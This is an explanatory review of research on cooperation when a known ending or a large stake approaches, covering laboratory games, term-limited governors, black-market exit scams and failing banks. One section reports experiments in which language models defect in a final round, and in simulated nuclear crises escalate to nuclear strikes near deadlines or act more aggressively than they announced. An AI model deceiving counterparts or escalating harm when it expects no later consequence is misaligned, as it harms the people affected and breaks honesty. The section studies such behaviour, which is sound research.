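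A higher chance of continuing also makes a game longer on average, so people might cooperate more simply because they expect more rounds. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the two effects with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether play would continue. A 1/2 chance of continuing gave an average of two rounds, and a 3/4 chance gave an average of four. In the other sessions, pairs played exactly two or exactly four rounds and knew the number in advance. Nobody met the same partner twice, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that a player's conduct couldn't influence that player's later partners.

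From the fourth paid game onwards, when the students had some experience, they cooperated at these rates:

| Round | 3/4 chance of another round | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 35% |
| Second | 41% | 22% |
| Third | 39% | 19% |
| Fourth | 35% | 11% |

When pairs played only one round, about 10% cooperated, much as in the last round of four. The shorter games showed the same gap, with 31% cooperating in the first round when the ending was random and 13% when it was fixed. The students hadn't overestimated how long the random games would last. When Dal Bó asked people in an additional experiment to estimate the length, 93% gave the right number or a lower one. But a known ending reduced cooperation less than backward induction implies, since a third of the students still cooperated in the first of four rounds.

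Dal Bó's experiment also tested the restraint condition directly. A student who betrayed a cooperating partner gained 35 points in one version of the game and 25 in the other, a difference worth five cents. In both versions, each later round of mutual betrayal gave him 30 points less than mutual cooperation. With a 1/2 chance of another round, d/(1 − d) equals 1, so the prospect of losing future cooperation could deter betrayal for a gain of up to 30 points. Both partners cooperated in 19% of rounds when the gain was 25 points and in 3% when it was 35.

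Other comparisons of random and fixed endings gave mixed results. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a study in which experienced players trusted each other more under random endings. They also cite a study by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which groups paid into a common fund. Contributions were no higher under random endings, but they fell more sharply from the first round to the last when the end was fixed.

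### Why meeting the restraint condition is not enough

Across the pooled experiments, people cooperated more when the future was long enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. By the seventh repeated game, 49% cooperated in the first round under those conditions, compared with 14% when the future was too short. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, in which each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games, found that cooperation fell to low levels with practice when it couldn't be an equilibrium.

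Even so, many people betray their partners when the condition holds. At a 7/8 chance of another round, first-round cooperation ranged from 30% to 86% depending on the payoffs. How far the stake lies below the limit seems to matter. Let one unit be the amount by which a round of mutual cooperation beats a round of mutual betrayal. In one set of experiments, betraying a cooperating partner gained 2.57 units, and Dal Bó and Fréchette asked players to write down their whole plan in advance:

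| Chance of another round | Largest stake the future can protect | Players who planned to betray in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 unit | 53% |
| 0.75 | 3 units | 47% |
| 0.9 | 9 units | 14% |
| 0.95 | 19 units | 22% |

When the limit rose from 1 unit to 3, cooperation became an equilibrium, but the share of players who always betrayed hardly fell. It fell a long way only when the limit reached more than three times the stake. (The last row comes from just 36 people, so the slight rise there may mean little.)

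The restraint condition leaves out what a player loses by cooperating with someone who betrays her. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9 and the gain from betrayal is 1 unit, far below the limit of 9. If she loses 1 unit by cooperating alone, the grim strategy is better than constant betrayal as long as she thinks there is at least an 11% chance that her partner is following it too. If she loses 20 units, she has to think the chance is at least 71%.

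Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate less the surer they need to be that the other player will cooperate. When they need to be more than 50% sure, they cooperate about as rarely as in a single-round game. In a decisive encounter, a side that holds back while its rival doesn't may lose nearly everything. Fear of that loss could therefore lead the sides to stop holding back even if neither had much to gain from striking.

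### What people do before a known last round

Selten and Stoecker (1986) had people play a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation was high in the first rounds and fell towards the end, and it broke down earlier as players gained experience. Selten and Stoecker took this as a sign that people were learning backward induction. Andreoni and Miller (1993) seemed to find the opposite in games of the same length, where the first betrayal came on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

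Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explained the conflict by reanalysing five earlier experiments and running a new one. In the new experiment, students at New York University played games of four or eight rounds, up to 30 times. Each round of mutual cooperation was worth 12 points more than one of mutual betrayal. Betraying a cooperating partner gained 12 points in the easy version and 36 in the difficult one.

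The second column of this table, calculated with their formula, shows how sure a player must be that her partner will cooperate until betrayed before she can expect to earn more by doing the same than by always betraying. The other columns compare the first 15 games with the later ones.

| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% |
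| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% |
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% |

A longer game seems to help cooperation mainly because it gives players more to gain from cooperating. Another common explanation is that players can't reason back through so many rounds. If that were the main reason, the difficult eight-round game should have produced more cooperation at the start than the easy four-round game, but the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

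At first, many of the students switched back and forth between cooperation and betrayal. With practice, most learned to cooperate until some chosen round, or until their partner betrayed them, and to betray from then on. In the easy eight-round game, this pattern fitted 57% of play in the first game and 89% in the last. The average first betrayal came later as the erratic early betrayals disappeared, which matches what Andreoni and Miller had found. But among pairs who both cooperated in the first round, the first betrayal came earlier with experience, as backward induction predicts. The most common round for that betrayal moved about one round earlier for every ten games.

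To estimate where this would end, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation after 1,000 games could still be above 80% in the first round, but it was about 20% in the fourth and 1% in the last. The simulation goes far beyond the 20 or 30 games the students played, and cooperation was still declining slowly when it stopped.

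Cooperation also breaks down earlier when the temptation to betray is larger. In Friedman and Oprea's eight-round games, which Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, the gain from betrayal ranged from two thirds of a unit to 4 units. By the last game, the first betrayal came on average in round 6.1 with the smallest gain and round 3.5 with the largest, although the loss from cooperating alone was also greater with the largest gain.

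Every round in these games carried the same stake. A decisive encounter on a known date would correspond to the last round, where hardly any experienced student cooperated, even though betrayal gained them at most about 16 cents.

### Large sums in a single encounter

The ultimatum game tests whether people will pay to refuse an unfair demand. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Researchers who compared stakes of $10 and $100 mostly found little difference. In Carpenter and colleagues (2005), average offers were 45% at the lower stake and 41% at the higher. Responders rejected none of 19 offers at $10 and one of 20 at $100. But responders have little reason to reject offers this close to half, whatever the stake.

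For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen and colleagues designed an experiment to produce many low offers and ran it in eight villages in Meghalaya, in northeast India. The largest sum was a thousand times the smallest and about a year's income, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a summary published in 2015. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share, and responders became less likely to reject any given share. At the highest stake, only one of 24 responders refused. With so few responders, the true rejection rate at that stake could be as high as a fifth, but the direction of the effect is clear.

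A tenth of the largest sum was worth more than five weeks' income, while a tenth of the smallest was worth about 4% of a day's income. People who would give up the smaller amount to punish a greedy stranger wouldn't necessarily give up the larger one. A proposer in Meghalaya who asked for most of a year's income could therefore be fairly confident of getting it.

Andersen and colleagues also varied whether participants had any wealth when they began the game. Those who had none rejected slightly fewer offers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

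Some generosity remains even when stakes are large. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to send back. *Does stake size matter in trust games* describes such a game in rural Bangladesh. People sent a smaller proportion when the stakes were higher, but most senders and receivers still sent substantial fractions at very large stakes.

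The television show *Golden Balls* ended with two contestants each secretly choosing to split or steal a jackpot. If both chose to split, they took half each. If only one stole, he took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler studied these choices, with jackpots that averaged over $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over what the researchers called "big peanuts", amounts that most people would consider serious money but that looked tiny beside the other sums in the show. Whether someone treats an encounter as decisive may therefore depend partly on what he compares it with.

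Contestants also took account of how their opponent had treated them earlier in the show. But van den Assem and colleagues found little sign that contestants were more likely to split when they had reason to expect their opponent to split.

*Golden Balls* made cooperation easier than a laboratory game does. A contestant whose opponent stole got nothing either way, so he lost no money by splitting, whereas in the usual prisoner's dilemma the victim would have done better to betray too. Viewers, friends and employers could also see who had stolen. A contestant who stole a $20,000 jackpot from someone willing to split gained $10,000, and his good name may have been worth more to him than that. The show is evidence about large stakes in front of an audience, which isn't the same as a one-shot encounter.

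### Hard lines and growing stakes

None of these experiments combined a huge stake with a repeated relationship and the ability to make binding commitments. No participant could eliminate another, and those who lost a jackpot left no poorer than when they arrived.

Evidence on taking a hard line over large sums comes from another television show, in which three contestants had to agree on who would get each of three unequal shares of a jackpot. Van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues (2015), in *Standing United or Falling Divided?*, found that contestants who announced that they wouldn't back down did well compared with the others, but only because the others got less. They didn't take home larger amounts themselves. Contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares, conceded less often and did take home more. An announcement is a weak commitment because a contestant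 can go back on it with some embarrassment, so it is closer to a leader's public pledge than to an irreversible commitment.

Stakes can also grow within a relationship. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) compared starting with small stakes and building up to larger ones with starting at high stakes, and their results favour starting small. This agrees with Watson's advice for partners who don't yet know each other, but that advice stops working once an opportunist can foresee a decisive stake.

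## Experiments with language models on horizons and deadlines

Researchers have run similar games with language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model can play thousands of rounds cheaply and write a reason for every choice. But it has nothing real at stake, and the reason it writes may not be what produced the choice.

### A game that may end after any round

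*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros. They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which successful strategies became more common. The chance that a game would end after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the version.

In the most common version of the game, a player gains as much by betraying a cooperating partner as it loses from one later round without cooperation. By the restraint condition, a player that cares only about its score can have reason to cooperate when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

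Google's Gemini became more ruthless as the expected length of the game shrank. OpenAI's models at first became more forgiving, and Payne writes that their readiness to cooperate proved catastrophic in hostile environments. The models' written reasons often referred to how long the game might last, but evidently those reasons can include a shorter future without the model becoming less cooperative.

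### The last of ten rounds

A known last round is a simpler test, because the player only has to notice that nobody can punish it afterwards. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play with the same partner and which round they were in.

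These are the rates at which some of the models cooperated:

| Model (developer) | First round | Ninth round | Tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 63% | 30% | 0% |
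| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2% | 1% | under 1% |

Affonso describes three types of model. Terminal cooperators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, still cooperate more than half the time in the last round. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate more than half the time in the ninth round and less than 10% of the time in the tenth. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than 20% of the time throughout. Some models fit none of these types. GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating at the end almost as completely as Gemini 3 Pro, but its cooperation had already dropped just below half by the ninth round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation by about half in the last round.

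Affonso favors the explanation that some models cooperate even in the last round because training taught them to value cooperation for its own sake. The reasons they write in that round still mention fairness and mutual benefit. He concedes that they may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. By his account, people cooperate only 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games, so these models would be unusual under either explanation.

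Claude Opus 4.6 may instead have been copying its opponent's last move. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. It met only scripted opponents, some of which always defected, so the 57% is an average over opponents that it treated very differently. Its cooperation rate hardly changed between the ninth and tenth rounds, as one would expect if it followed the same rule to the end.

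A one-round game could help separate these explanations, because a model that values cooperation should still cooperate, while a model that only returns favours would have no earlier favour to return.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is easier to explain. In the standard version, each player earns 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual betrayal, and a player who betrays a cooperating partner earns 5. One of the scripted opponents plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating with it for nine rounds and betraying it in the tenth and last earns 32, the best possible result. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and so does betraying from the ninth round on.

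But a scripted opponent never expects a betrayal at the end or defects earlier to pre-empt it. These trials therefore show that Gemini 3 Pro defects in the last round, as backward induction predicts, but not whether cooperation between two such models would unravel from the end.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round in 41 of 72 trials and Gemini 3 Pro in none of 61, a gap too large to be chance. The exact rates are less certain, because each of the most capable models played each opponent only once in each game. A methods note also gives much smaller samples, of 7 to 20 games per model, which don't match the counts in the paper's tables.

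A developer's next model may also behave differently from its last one. Among OpenAI's smallest models, overall cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3.

### Recognising a horizon without reasoning back from it

A model may also react to words such as "indefinite" because it associates them with cooperation, without working out what they mean for each round. Teo (2026) looked for this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using freely available Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

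Four copies of a model played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens, so contributing a token cost the contributor a net 0.6 and gave the other three a total of 1.2. If players know the number of rounds, backward induction implies that a selfish player should contribute nothing in any round.

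Teo compared a game with a known number of rounds with one that had a stated chance of continuing. The version of the largest model trained to follow instructions contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens per round when the end was uncertain. The smaller models and all versions without that training contributed about the same in both games.

The largest model did not cut its contributions in the last round, even when Teo pointed out that it was the last. The only exception was at one randomness setting, and Teo treated it as noise. Human contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

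Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response to the general kind of game instead of working out a response to the current round. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't rule out the explanation Affonso favours for Claude, since a model that valued contributing for its own sake would also keep contributing to the end. The study covers one family of fairly small models, and Teo notes that the larger models in Affonso's tests do defect in the last round. Backward induction may therefore appear only in larger models.

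If some models respond mainly to wording, an experiment that announces a deadline in dramatic language may measure the effect of the language more than that of the deadline.

### Simulated nuclear crises with deadlines

Payne put three models in charge of fictional nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

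Nine of the 21 games had no deadline in the scenario, although the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. Payne scored each action on a scale the models couldn't see, where 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a first nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Leaving out three games that models played against copies of themselves, the results were:

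| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under a deadline. Claude's own behaviour hardly changed, but its win rate fell from 100% to 33%, mainly because GPT-5.2 had become a more dangerous opponent. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

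One of those losses came in a contest for mineral deposits, which would all go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn began. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons. It then won with a limited nuclear strike. Claude had predicted another conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced in each of the previous five turns.

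In another game, GPT-5.2 was losing on turn 19 of 20 and wrote that this turn had to prepare for the last one. It chose several nuclear strikes on military targets. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and here it turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. It did the same in one other game, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

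Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. Such training might make a model reluctant to escalate until it faces certain defeat, and might still limit what it does after that. GPT-5.2 did try to spare cities even in its most extreme attacks. But Payne acknowledges he can't establish the cause without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

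The rules also made a last-minute attack attractive. Escalation was often a good bet in these games, rather than a gamble that a side would take only because it was about to lose everything. It won territory, the opponent had no later turn in which to retaliate, and the winner didn't have to live with the damage.

Claude also took advantage of a last turn. In one game without a deadline, it was badly behind GPT-5.2 on turn 40, the last possible turn. It announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but instead threatened to destroy its opponent's cities. It won that game, as it did all its games without a deadline against the other models. So GPT-5.2 may not be the only one of these models that becomes more dangerous when time runs out.

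### What else changed with the deadline

Payne used different stories for the games with deadlines than for those without, and the deadline stories gave the models other reasons to escalate. In one, he told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, he said that defeat would destroy the government and that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines had stories about reassuring allies or about a rising power challenging an established one.

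Payne admits he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story, but argues that each model behaved consistently across several stories. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike story when he didn't enforce the deadline. Comparing the same story with and without an enforced deadline would be much better, but his list of games without deadlines doesn't include that story, and he doesn't say how many times he tried it.

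The same scenario can lead to different outcomes. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 by turn 4. When Claude faced Gemini in that scenario, it first pulled its forces back because it considered the intelligence about an imminent attack too uncertain to act on. It later escalated gradually and won.

The number of games is also small. Randomly dividing GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses between four games without a deadline and eight with one would produce a split this lopsided about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents in each group, with three of the four games without a deadline against Claude and five of the eight with a deadline against Gemini, the weakest player overall. A single mistake in the records could matter too. According to one footnote, Claude beat GPT-5.2 in a game with a deadline, but the table of results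 shows no such win.

### Trust earned while little was at stake

Payne found that Claude behaved somewhat like an opportunist who stays honest until a large prize is at stake. For actions below 200 on his scale, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than announced 70% of the time for actions between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time for actions above 500. Its opponents didn't adapt, even though they could see its recent record and were reminded of its worst betrayals for longer.

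The percentages alone don't establish Payne's claim that this is deliberate trust-building. Any player that sometimes escalates without warning will show most of its surprises among its more extreme actions, because an action of 850 can exceed what the player announced much more easily than an action of 40 can.

It is also unclear how much an announcement could deceive anyone. One passage in Payne's paper describes announcements as a way to communicate before both sides act, but according to another, each side saw the other's announcement only in the following turn. If the second is right, a false announcement couldn't mislead an opponent about the current turn and could only affect the player's reputation afterwards.

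GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint left its opponents unprepared. In the game that ended on turn 19, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. GPT-5.2 may not have planned this. On the final turn it announced the same level of attack that it chose, and Payne leaves open whether it was exploiting its reputation or had changed its behaviour as the deadline approached. Either way, Gemini's prediction was reasonable after 18 turns of evidence, but it was wrong on the turn that mattered most.

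### Models that would not yield

Payne's models rarely gave in to threats, unlike the consequentialists Kokotajlo describes. Of 285 explicit conditional threats, only 77 led the opponent to take a milder action in the next turn. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started.

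The models often justified this by appealing to reputation. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, rivals around the world would learn that pressure worked on it, though no such rivals took part. In several scenarios, Payne had told the models that allies or other powers were watching, so they were partly following their instructions. Still, concern for reputation made them more aggressive, even though there was no later encounter in which a reputation could help them.

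Two sides that believed each other's threats weren't necessarily safer. When Claude played itself, each side usually judged the other highly credible, but they began using nuclear weapons on turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides also trusted each other's word, and neither went beyond talking about nuclear weapons in 40 turns. There was only one game of each kind, so the results may be better evidence about the two models than about credibility.

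### Larger payoffs

Developers have since replaced the models Payne tested. A test of current models would still leave out much of the problem if it varied only the deadline and not the size of the stake.

Affonso cites a 2026 paper as evidence that models' cooperation varies with the stakes. In his own prisoner's dilemmas, the payoff for betraying a cooperating partner ranges from 4 to 7, but his round-by-round results combine these games. Even when that payoff is 7, a player gets only 4 more by betraying than by cooperating, and each later round of lost cooperation reduces its payoff by 2. A player that betrays in the first round could lose up to 18 over the other nine, so the possible future loss is still larger than the immediate gain.

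In a direct test, the fifth of ten rounds would be worth a hundred times as much as each of the others, and the models would know this in advance. In the standard game, a model that betrayed a cooperating partner in that round would gain 200 points and could lose at most 10 over the remaining five rounds as a result. A model that cooperates only to protect its payoffs in later rounds should therefore betray its partner in the fifth, while one that values cooperation for its own sake might not.

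## What firms, officials, banks and states do near a known end or a decisive loss

A governor in her last legally allowed term is in much the same position as a player in the last round of a ten-round game. Some American states limit governors' terms, others don't, and several have changed their rules. This lets researchers compare, outside the laboratory, governors who can't run again with governors who can.

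### Governors who cannot run again

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. In their model, a governor who hopes for re-election builds a reputation with voters, and a term limit removes that incentive. They found that taxes and spending changed when a limit prevented a Democratic governor from running again, and that state income fell. A working-paper version also reported that the Democratic party seemed to do worse at the polls afterwards, so the party still had a reputation to lose even though the departing governor no longer needed one.

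When Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, offered an explanation. Early in the period, most governors who faced a term limit could serve only one term, but many states later allowed two. A governor in her second and last term has less reason to work hard, but she has more experience and has won re-election, which weeds out some incompetent governors.

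To separate these effects, Alt and colleagues looked at 14 states that moved from one-term to two-term limits, using data from 1950 to 2000. This table compares two groups of governors with those who were in their first term and couldn't run again:

| | Spending per person | Taxes per person | Yearly economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term, can run again | 4.8% lower | 3.9% lower | 0.66 points higher |
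| Second term, cannot run again | 4.1% lower | 3.0% lower | 0.45 points higher (not clearly different from zero) |

Both groups in the top row are in their first term, so the difference between them shows the effect of being able to run again. Growth in these states averaged 2.4% a year, so 0.66 points is a substantial difference. But the two rows differ by only 0.7 percentage points on spending. Comparing first-term and last-term governors under a two-term limit would show almost no effect from the known ending, because the last-term governors' greater competence hides it.

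The prospect of re-election can keep a governor working in her first term, even when voters and governors know from the start that she will slack off in her second. Backward induction could remove this incentive if voters gained nothing by re-electing her, but in the same paper's model they can gain. Suppose that half of new governors are competent. A competent governor always succeeds if she works hard and succeeds 70% of the time if she doesn't, while an incompetent one never succeeds. A governor who succeeded in her first term must be competent, so re-electing her gives voters a 70% chance of success even though she will slack off. Voters therefore prefer her to a hard-working newcomer, who has only a 50% chance.

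It is harder to say whether higher spending in a last term means the governor has stopped trying. Alt and colleagues follow earlier research in treating low taxes and spending as signs of effort, partly because voters tend to punish governors for rapid increases. But some governors may want to spend more. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a term limit can lead politicians to follow their own preferences more closely, which helps voters find out who shares theirs. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off overall. List and Sturm found that electoral incentives also had strong effects on governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000.

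Other officials show similar but uneven effects. According to the studies Alt and colleagues review, retiring members of Congress vote less often, but researchers disagree about whether they vote differently. Brazilian mayors who can't run again are more corrupt on average than those who can.

These officials still face limits in their last term. A governor who raises spending by 5% has to deal with a legislature and the courts, and may want another job afterwards.

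### Market operators who choose the last day

The operators of online black markets face fewer restraints. These markets sell drugs and other illegal goods, and many hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive, so that the seller can't keep the money without delivering. But this means the operators hold thousands of small payments. In March 2015, the operators of Evolution, one of the largest of these markets, disappeared with bitcoins that news reports valued at about $12 million. In 2019, US prosecutors alleged that the three men who ran Wall Street Market had taken about $11 million from its customers.

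Suppose a market handles sales of $1 million a week, keeps 4% as commission and holds each payment for two weeks. Its operators earn $40,000 a week and could steal $2 million at any time. If there is a 1% chance each week that the police will close the market, their future commissions are worth about $3.96 million, so they do better to stay honest. If that chance rises to 2%, the commissions are worth $1.96 million, and they do better to take the money.

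Growth alone doesn't necessarily tempt the operators to steal the money in escrow, because their commissions grow with it, but fear of arrest can tempt them however much they hold.

Governors know when their last term will end, but the operators of a black market choose when to leave. Their customers know the operators might steal their money, but not when. They keep buying because each of them risks only one payment at a time, while the operators can take everybody's payments at once. Some markets reduce this risk by requiring two of three parties to approve a payment, so the operators can't take the money alone.

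Some operators leave without stealing. In August 2015, those running Agora, another very large market, announced they were suspending it because of a security weakness and gave customers time to withdraw their money. They may have hoped to reopen, or they may have been unwilling to steal. The thefts show how much an operator can take at the end, but not how often operators pass up the chance.

### Why an actor close to ruin prefers a bad gamble

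Unlike an operator who steals, someone who is about to lose everything has no valuable future to give up. They may take a risk that is bad on average because it is their only chance of survival. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and owes its depositors 100. If it does nothing, regulators will close it and its owners will get nothing. It can instead make an investment with a 20% chance of raising its assets by 35 and an 80% chance of reducing them by 25. On average the investment loses 13.

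| | Do nothing | Gamble succeeds (20%) | Gamble fails (80%) | Average from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 95 | 130 | 70 | 82 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Depositors or their insurer lose | 5 | 0 | 30 | 24 |

The owners gain 6 on average from a gamble that costs everybody else 19, because they get all the profit if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails.

Now suppose that a bank with a good reputation can expect future business worth 50, and that the gamble would ruin its reputation even if it succeeded. The owners still prefer to gamble, because if they were cautious, regulators would close the bank and its reputation would be worth nothing to them. If the gamble didn't damage the bank's reputation, the future business would make gambling more attractive, because the owners benefit from it only if the bank survives. Their average gain would rise from 6 to 16.

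Reputation has some force if the bank can survive without gambling. With assets of 105, its owners would have 5 left after paying depositors, plus the value V of staying in business. The same gamble would give them 40 plus V if it succeeded, and nothing otherwise. Caution is better if

5 + V > 0.2 × (40 + V),

which is true when V is above 3.75. A modest future is enough to restrain the owners of the bank with assets of 105, but no future, however valuable, restrains the owners of the bank with 95.

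The example works only if someone else bears the loss. Depositors who understood the gamble would withdraw their money or demand more interest, but they have little reason to do either if the government insures their deposits. Moral hazard is economists' term for the temptation to take more risk when others will bear the loss.

### Failing savings institutions and distressed banks

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned, and a realistic valuation of those loans would have shown that they were insolvent. Regulators let many of them stay open, and new laws allowed them to make riskier loans. The federal government insured deposits of up to $100,000, so even a thrift in serious trouble could attract new money by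 offering a high rate.

Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation calculated in 2000 that 1,043 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995, at a cost of about $153 billion, of which taxpayers bore about $124 billion. Economists often cite these failures as the classic case of gambling for resurrection, but the total cost includes losses from rising interest rates and falling property prices, which would have occurred even if no thrift had gambled.

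The economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer argued in 1993 that some owners were looting their thrifts rather than trying to save them. When the government will cover what a business owes, its owner gains by paying himself more today than the business is worth, even if that ensures its failure. Such an owner resembles the operators of Evolution more than a gambler, because he profits whether or not the institution survives.

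The idea that troubled banks gamble has been common among economists for decades, as Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) note in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* They tested it in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020) on US banks from 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, periods that each included a banking crisis. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth for both capital as a share of assets and a score measuring how far it was from default. By their estimates, such a bank had roughly a 20% chance of failing within three years, compared with about 2% for banks in general.

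On average, these banks became more cautious. In the year after they became distressed, they raised their capital by about 0.8% of assets outside a crisis, and by less during one. They closed branches, cut staff and dividends, and took in fewer deposits. Their earnings became steadier and their bad loans declined. They also lent less to their own executives, although one might expect executives who foresaw failure to take more for themselves.

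This is strong evidence against the claim that distressed banks typically gamble, but it doesn't refute the model. Most of the distressed banks didn't fail, so most still had a future to protect, like the bank with assets of 105. Managers also care about their jobs, and regulators watch weak banks closely. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an average can hide some banks that gambled, and that banks might have become even more cautious without deposit insurance. Their data begin in 1985 and so omit the first years in which insolvent thrifts stayed open.

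The banks that failed also shrank their assets, cut staff and stopped paying dividends in the quarters before they failed. Their debts still grew relative to their assets, but mainly because they were losing money and most didn't raise new capital.

### Leaders who are losing a war

A political leader who will lose power if defeated can be in the same position as the insolvent bank's owners. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) considers how voters can control a leader who knows more than they do about a foreign war. Voters can discourage reckless wars by removing leaders who lose them. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives a leader a reason to keep fighting or to escalate, because he will lose office if he stops.

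In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that the danger depends on what happens to a leader after a moderate defeat. An elected leader may lose office but usually keeps his life and liberty. A dictator can often stay in power by repressing his opponents. The most dangerous leaders run regimes in between, which exclude much of the population from power but can't repress it completely. They may face exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat, so a total defeat would be little worse for them. Goemans expected such leaders to raise their demands when they learned they were losing, because they would need enough from the war to satisfy people at home.

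Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, turned a similar idea into a model in which neither side has any private information. Each leader cares only about staying in office and needs the support of more than half of a group of n people. If each person supports the leader with probability s, the leader's chance of staying is approximately

Φ[√n × (s − 1/2)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The model doesn't assume that leaders enjoy risk. A leader who is likely to lose office wants to take risks, because a better result would help him more than a worse one would hurt him. A leader who is safely in office wants to avoid them for the opposite reason.

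Suppose n is 200 and s is the share of the disputed prize that the leader's country receives. A guaranteed 40% of the prize gives him only an 8% chance of staying in office. If he instead chooses a military strategy with a 65% chance of winning 62% of the prize and a 35% chance of winning nothing, his country still gets 40% on average, but his chance of staying in office rises to about 62%. He would even prefer a 10% chance of winning 62% of the prize to the guaranteed 40%, although his country would then get only 6% on average.

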